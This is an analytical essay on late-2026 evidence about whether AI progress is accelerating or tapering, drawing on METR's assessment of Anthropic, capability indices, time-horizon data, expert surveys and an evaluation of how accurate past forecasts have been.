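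A deliberate pause does slow progress, but the slowdown may have nothing to do with technical limits. Growth can return to its old rate after a pause, and even a permanent restriction on the speed of progress would leave the technical ceiling where it was. The returns parameter can help distinguish a chosen slowdown from one caused by a technical limit. If each unit of research still produces as much as before but companies are doing less of it, the slowdown is a choice.

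## What do the measurements show at the end of 2026?

No public measure of AI capability showed a taper at the end of 2026. Anthropic's models seemed to be improving about twice as fast as before, while the main industry-wide index had risen at a steady pace since 2024. But internal OpenAI figures showed very little improvement in the length of research tasks its AI could reliably finish alone.

### Anthropic's pace

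On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, seen internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

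The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a result Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a fixed number of AECI points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, as on the ECI, the growth rate of Anthropic's time horizons has risen too.

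The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied its analysis choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. A company catching up improves faster than the leader for a while, even if the leader's pace never changes.

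The result also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. In April, after testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was 1.86-fold if the new trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it started with Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

A single unusually good model can have this effect. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and one model adds an extra 14 points. The index gains 29 points that year, nearly twice the usual amount, although the trend is the same before and after the jump. The next year it gains 15 points again, which people could easily mistake for a taper.

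Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The best evidence against that reading comes from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Three models are not many, but a one-off jump should have made the estimate fall as newer models were added.

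### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so that can't be the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses this guess to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (80% of a 0.9 increase is 0.72). Less than three months earlier, the probability from the group's own model of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

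According to Naam's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out only a faster increase in training compute. Anthropic could have spent more on staff, on experiments, or on running the AI systems that help its researchers. Spending on those systems is both an input and a contribution from AI, so explanations based on inputs and on AI's contribution partly overlap.

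In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing reply as a negative one in that survey.

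A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubled pace overall. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the whole job would take about half as long.

Other internal figures have similar problems. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the figure.

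An experiment is more convincing than any of these. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training script. People with Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

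This compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But it was a pilot with one task, which had an obvious measure of success. A better model may help much less with choosing which problem to work on or noticing that an experiment is misleading.

### Had AI already doubled the pace?

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. METR also read a private version, in which the company was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than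 "less than two".

METR's November conclusion contradicts Anthropic less directly than it seems to, because METR's factor of two includes every cause of the acceleration, while Anthropic was talking about the part due to AI. The AI Futures Project interprets METR's figures to mean that this part is about 1.7, which is also less than two.

The errors are much too large to distinguish 1.7 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the November evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

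Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra herself calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

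The redactions matter particularly for predicting a taper, because any evidence of a limit a year away would probably be in the redacted text. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### The index for the whole industry

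Epoch AI's index shows an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, to each of four capability measures and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Progress on the index therefore sped up once, in 2024, and has stayed at roughly the same rate since. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every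 four months.

Anthropic's index, by contrast, suggests a second acceleration from late 2025. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, offers a partial explanation in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks in which an AI works through many steps by itself, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index comes more from mathematics. He would give Anthropic's index more weight because coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop.

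Todd is probably right about which skills matter more for the loop. But Anthropic's index also includes models that nobody outside the company can use, and Anthropic started out behind other leading companies. Its acceleration would be stronger evidence about the future of AI if those companies had accelerated as much by the same measure. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that they haven't.

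The 2024 acceleration might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing. If this kind of training starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples, it would use the entire total before the end of the fourth year. After that, it could grow only threefold a year. Epoch AI's index had shown no such slowdown by September 2026, but reinforcement learning could still have had room to grow.

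### Time horizons beyond the longest tasks

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024. The horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups were closer to four months.

Part of that change could come from tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. But the rapid growth continued above 30 minutes. METR estimated a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, a doubling every three to four months.

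After that, METR's tests became too easy. METR can estimate a model's 50% time horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. METR has said its original task suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours, and in May 2026 it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. If a test had just ten tasks of about that length and a model had an even chance at each, it would solve between three and seven of them about 89% of the time. A model that solved seven would seem to have a much longer horizon than one that solved three, although the two could be equally capable.

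Adding longer tasks to METR's tests takes more work, because people have to do them first. According to Understanding AI, programmers took about eight hours on one task, which was to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by rewriting parts of it to run on graphics chips. Timing a month-long task would take an expert a month per attempt, and METR would need several attempts to get a reasonable average.

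METR released a new set of measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR estimated how long the added long tasks would take people, so errors in those estimates would cause errors in the time horizon.

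Some abilities were still growing exponentially in the new tests, but AI did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider a single one useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't measure how fast judgment is improving, since a model that produces no useful evaluations this year could produce many next year. They show that a model can have a long time horizon on programming tasks without being equally good at deciding what is worth doing. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

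The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell AI, tracks AI hacking ability separately. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that recent models did better on its cyber tasks than the earlier trend implied, which is some evidence of acceleration. But it is easy to check whether a program has broken into a computer, so hacking may be another field where AI improves unusually fast.

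### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on 21 November, Naam argues that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for AI on the company's own research tasks, broken down by how long each task would take a person. In November, it released a longer, more detailed series that used a revised method. When Google DeepMind announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, it published a similar chart covering a single period.

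Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. Predictions based on ECI scores and METR's older data were roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times too high, and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too high. The prediction in the *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

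Much of the gap may arise because the figures are based on how long tasks take different kinds of people. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might finish some tasks up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's figures reflect the time their own specialists would need, correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about fourfold and threefold. With a doubling every four months, AI would close those gaps in seven or eight months.

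If real-world time horizons grew as fast as benchmark ones, even the uncorrected 33-fold gap would only be a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months. Slower real-world growth would be a much bigger problem for anyone who predicts a takeoff from benchmarks, because the delay would get longer every month.

Naam finds that growth was indeed slower. OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success was roughly flat from January to July, and from June to October it grew far more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. If it had doubled every four months, it would have become nearly five times as long between January and October. OpenAI changed its method between the January and October releases, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change would need to have had a very large effect to explain the gap with the benchmarks.

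### The replies

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who writes as Mouthy Infidel. The critic argues that ECI, METR's time horizons and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending these trends points to transformative AI arriving very early. Hanania regards AI as a normal technology and prefers market indicators. He thinks Naam's comparison shows that the graphs can mislead.

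Three measures show exponential growth, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one test. But all three consist mostly of self-contained tasks that a computer can score, so they provide little evidence about progress on other kinds of work.

A better reply comes from Todd's earlier post, which reports that many people expect time horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially. Once AI has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks that take weeks, it should be able to apply them to tasks that take months. If workplace tasks depend on those skills too, their time horizons could stay flat for a year and then lengthen suddenly. This is possible, but the OpenAI data show no sign of it yet, and the same argument could be used to explain away flat results however long they lasted.

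Some of the people Naam criticises had expected a gap between benchmark times and real ones. He credits METR with understanding the difference and working to reduce it, and says the *AI 2027* team had warned that the two might not match. None of them appears to have predicted growth as slow as OpenAI's.

### How both trends can be true

AI can improve quickly on benchmarks but slowly at work because work includes tasks that benchmarks don't test. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both depend on checkable answers, so companies train AI most effectively on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. A research job might also require the AI to guess what a colleague meant, or to decide which of two odd results deserves a second look.

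A model's 80% time horizon is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with task length. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task gets twice as long. If 15% of workplace tasks fail for other reasons, such as unclear instructions, the model has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. That cuts its 80% time horizon to a quarter of what it would have been. If 19% of tasks fail this way, the horizon falls to a twentieth.

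A constant rate of such failures would explain why workplace time horizons are short, but not why they grow slowly. To explain the slow growth, the rate would have to rise, which might happen if researchers gave AI vaguer requests as they came to trust it more. In the example, an increase from 15% to 19% would cancel a fivefold improvement in the model, or about nine months of benchmark progress. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks is meant to remove this kind of error, and he says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. Checking whether he is right would require measuring success rates on the same set of real tasks with each new model.

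Unaided success also doesn't measure how much AI helps people. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and participants in its November experiment worked with the AI throughout. Anthropic's doubled pace and OpenAI's 16-minute tasks could therefore reflect the same stage of progress, in which AI makes researchers much faster but can't replace them.

Naam's evidence is strong against the claim that a nine-hour benchmark time horizon means AI can reliably do a day's work alone, but much weaker against the claim that research has sped up. A software intelligence explosion, however, requires full automation, which depends on what AI can do without help. OpenAI's and Google's data deserve more weight on that question than any benchmark.

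### Is anything tapering?

| Series | Latest reading | Shape so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index (AECI) | Yearly gain about 1.9 times the earlier rate | Acceleration since late 2025, with a wide margin of error |
| Epoch AI's index (ECI) | 14 to 16 points a year | Accelerated in 2024, steady since |
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours in May 2026 | Growth rate rose in 2024; recent rate unclear |
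| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks | Recent models above the earlier trend in May 2026 | Acceleration |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | About 16 minutes, as adjusted by Naam | Roughly flat until July 2026, then slow growth |
| Google's research tasks, 80% success | About nine minutes | One period only, so no trend |

Only OpenAI's series looks anything like a slowdown. A taper requires an earlier period of faster growth, but the series starts in January 2026, too late to show whether there was one. The time horizon may have grown quickly in 2025 and then stalled, or it may always have grown slowly.

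A taper could also have begun without showing up in any of these figures. If companies stopped increasing their spending on hardware, the ECI's yearly gain might drop from about 16 points to 10. After six months the index would be only three points below the old trend, a gap that one delayed release could easily cause. OpenAI had shelved a release in September, so a dip that autumn would have been hard to interpret.

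## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have they been?

No public measurement shows AI progress tapering off yet, so any claim about when it will is a forecast. Most published forecasts give a date for a milestone, such as human-level AI. Two people can agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and still disagree about whether progress will then speed up dramatically, continue as before or stop. Only a few surveys and models cover the shape of progress directly.

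### What the surveys ask about an explosion

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the third round, in which 2,778 people took part, 15% of those invited. All had published in leading AI venues the year before. About 300 people answered each of three questions on an intelligence explosion.

One question presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". Among respondents, 29% gave the argument more than a 60% chance of being broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% gave it a 40% chance or less.

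The other two questions asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One group estimated the chance that, within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The remaining group estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same periods, where "vastly better" could mean vastly cheaper.

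*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the median answers with those from earlier rounds. The last row gives the year by which researchers thought HLMI had an even chance of existing.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument broadly correct | About even | About even | About even |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
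| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected HLMI 13 years sooner than those in the 2022 survey, but their median answers about what would follow it were the same. They may have thought the new models were evidence about when HLMI would arrive but not about how progress would go afterward. Or opinion may have shifted without moving the medians, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 20% and 80%.

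Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but gave it a substantial probability. The typical respondent thought a tenfold speed-up was much less likely to come within two years than to take between two and thirty years, which is a slow or moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

The thirty-year answer is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks, because "rate" could mean either the yearly gain or the growth rate. If technology improved by a constant 8% a year, the yearly gain would be ten times as large after thirty years. A respondent thinking of yearly gains could therefore give a high probability without expecting the growth rate to rise.

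The questions also don't cover how the speed-up ends. If progress became ten times as fast in year eight and was back to normal by year fifteen, an answer of "within thirty years" would still be correct. The answers don't show whether respondents expect runaway growth or a speed-up that peaks and tapers off.

Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on forecasts. Participants who gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. People who considered the automation of all occupations, instead of all tasks, gave it a 50% chance by 2116, nearly 70 years later than for HLMI. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain that gap. They also warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting.

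AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round, held in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The even-odds date for HLMI moved to 2042, and the date for all occupations to 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds participants through published papers and those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and most of the progress in reasoning models had happened since they were collected.

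*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers are still divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible. It defines an explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". By some measures AI capabilities already grow exponentially, so a researcher could accept this definition and expect only the present trend to continue.

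### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025. The panel repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, the use of AI in science, and AI's adoption and social effects.

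In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%, so someone who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%.

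*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Several trajectories could lead to that level of impact. AI might advance steadily until 2040, or improve rapidly by 2030 and spend the next ten years spreading through the economy.

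The medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The panel estimated the chance that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### What changed at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a model of AI research. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reported that the team's timelines had shortened slightly and that better modelling had made it "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the team moved its forecasts by years.

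Lifland and colleagues' 10 November update is mainly about the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Everyone on the team now thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

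The team also gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. TED-AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

They reached the date for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
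| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The team's own model, using only runs that match the estimated speed-up for November | February 2027 |

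The methods that extrapolate research taste (skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing), reported productivity and task automation don't allow for any further speed-up from AI doing more of the research. The forecast therefore assumes an explosion only after SAR, which would arrive in 2027 or 2028 if the recent pace continued. If SAR arrived in the middle of 2027, TED-AI would have about six months to appear before 2028, and a probability of 35–65% for that implies very fast progress.

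The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on the same few facts about Anthropic. The filtered model is the most questionable. It keeps only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November, the figure the team drew from METR's report. Such runs were rare in the August forecast, so the filter selects those in which AI's contribution grows unusually fast, and these naturally produce an early SAR. If part of the real acceleration came from something outside the model, such as Anthropic catching up with its competitors, the filtered model would overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

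The 1.7 figure is rough. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout that range, the speed-up due to AI is between about 1.2 and 2.6.

When Lifland and colleagues required a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, SAR came later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in those runs than in a typical run that reached 1.7. They list possible reasons why their model's predictions were off, but call the analysis highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion. Until they know what went wrong, it's hard to say which of the model's other predictions to keep.

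The model covers the period after SAR because it estimates how automation changes the pace of research. But the headline forecasts stop at TED-AI and give no date at which progress peaks. The only slowdown the team mentions in them is a deliberate one, which it advocates but assumes won't happen.

### Christiano, Mowshowitz and Ord

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, made some of the most alarming predictions of November 2026 in three days of talks and an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Mother Jones reports that Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano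 wants to pause development until alignment and security are much better.

Christiano's "a reasonable chance" will be hard to score because it isn't a number. If nothing terrible has happened by May 2027, he could have been badly wrong, or he could have described a risk that didn't materialise.

Mother Jones calls the six-month prediction an outlier even among the people most worried about AI, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years. Ajeya Cotra, who is married to Christiano, is also alarmed and thinks some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These forecasters know one another and were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

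Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is in the right direction, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Assuming no effort to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to it by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

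He is cautious because small differences in how quickly progress accelerates produce large differences in dates. Suppose AI research must become a thousand times as productive to reach some milestone, which takes about ten doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the milestone is 26 months away. If each takes only 5% less time, it's 32 months away, and if each takes 5% more time, it's more than 50 months away. A few months of data could easily fit all three patterns.

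Toby Ord's forecast is far broader. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives his median as 2038 for transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, he sees a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before mid-2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126 or never.

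Ord gave these figures in July, before METR's visit to Anthropic. The new evidence about Anthropic's pace might have changed them, but his main reason for doubt is that AI systems have repeatedly gone from poor to excellent on the latest benchmark, after which people noticed another ability the systems lacked. Nobody knows whether one such missing ability remains or ten, and steady progress on the known ones can't show how many are left.

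In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI clever enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, and writes that progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical" when there is far more AI talent than computing power.

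These dates refer to different things.

| Who | Milestone | Even-odds date | When they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | 2038 | July 2026 |
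| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | 2027 | November 2026 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. An AI could excel at AI research and still be a poor lawyer, and it couldn't repair a roof. But definitions alone don't explain how SAR could arrive in 2027 and AGI only around 2050. If automated researchers made AI improve explosively, they would soon produce AI that was good at every other kind of mental work. Someone who accepts both dates must think that automated research won't speed up progress for long, or that other jobs need something it can't quickly supply. The gap between the two dates is therefore an indirect forecast of the trajectory's shape, which forecasters who give only one date don't provide.

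### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders, the general public and himself. He had been one of the more optimistic members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
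| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
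| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, since things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd calls that a small error, but 18 months is three times as long as they predicted.

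Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

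Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks like much less progress.

All five benchmark and business measures depended on whether the post-2024 trend would continue, so they aren't independent tests. Forecasters who doubted the trend were wrong several times for the same reason. The measures also favour things that AI is good at. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. METR's benchmark is also weak evidence of reliability at work, where the 80% time horizon was about 16 minutes according to Naam's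 figures from OpenAI.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of people whose opinions were typical of the AI safety community. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. These benchmark forecasts looked only one year ahead and came from people who already expected rapid progress, so their accuracy doesn't contradict Todd's finding about superforecasters and the public.

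The *AI 2027* scenario also did well by the standards of its time. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of the speed it described. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario's own team had earlier put the overall pace at 65%, but Second Thoughts points out that this score came mostly from benchmarks and data-centre construction. The team estimated that AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the scenario predicted.

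By November 2026, the same team thought this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown enormously in the meantime, or the earlier estimate may have been much too low or the later one too high. The speed-up also matters most for whether progress accelerates, and the benchmarks in Todd's comparison don't measure it.

Older model-based forecasts were wrong on a similar point. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of models built by Cotra and Davidson. The models were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but they put algorithmic improvement at 30% a year, and it turned out to be about 200%, a tripling each year. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a 14-fold improvement and the higher rate a 59,000-fold one. Cotra had based her estimate mainly on one paper about a single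 image-recognition task.

Cotra's model was far off on algorithmic progress, even though there was a historical trend to base the estimate on. A forecast of when AI progress will taper depends on even less certain inputs, such as the returns parameter r and the distance to the limits of software, and there is no historical trend for AI research that AI does alone.

### Can a record like this help with a taper?

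Suppose one forecaster expects AI to keep improving at its present pace indefinitely, and another expects the same pace until 2030, then a sharp slowdown. They make the same predictions for 2026, so they get the same scores. Todd's results are evidence against forecasts of a plateau by now, including any based on the Wharton team's simple S-curve, but they can't show which of these two forecasters is right.

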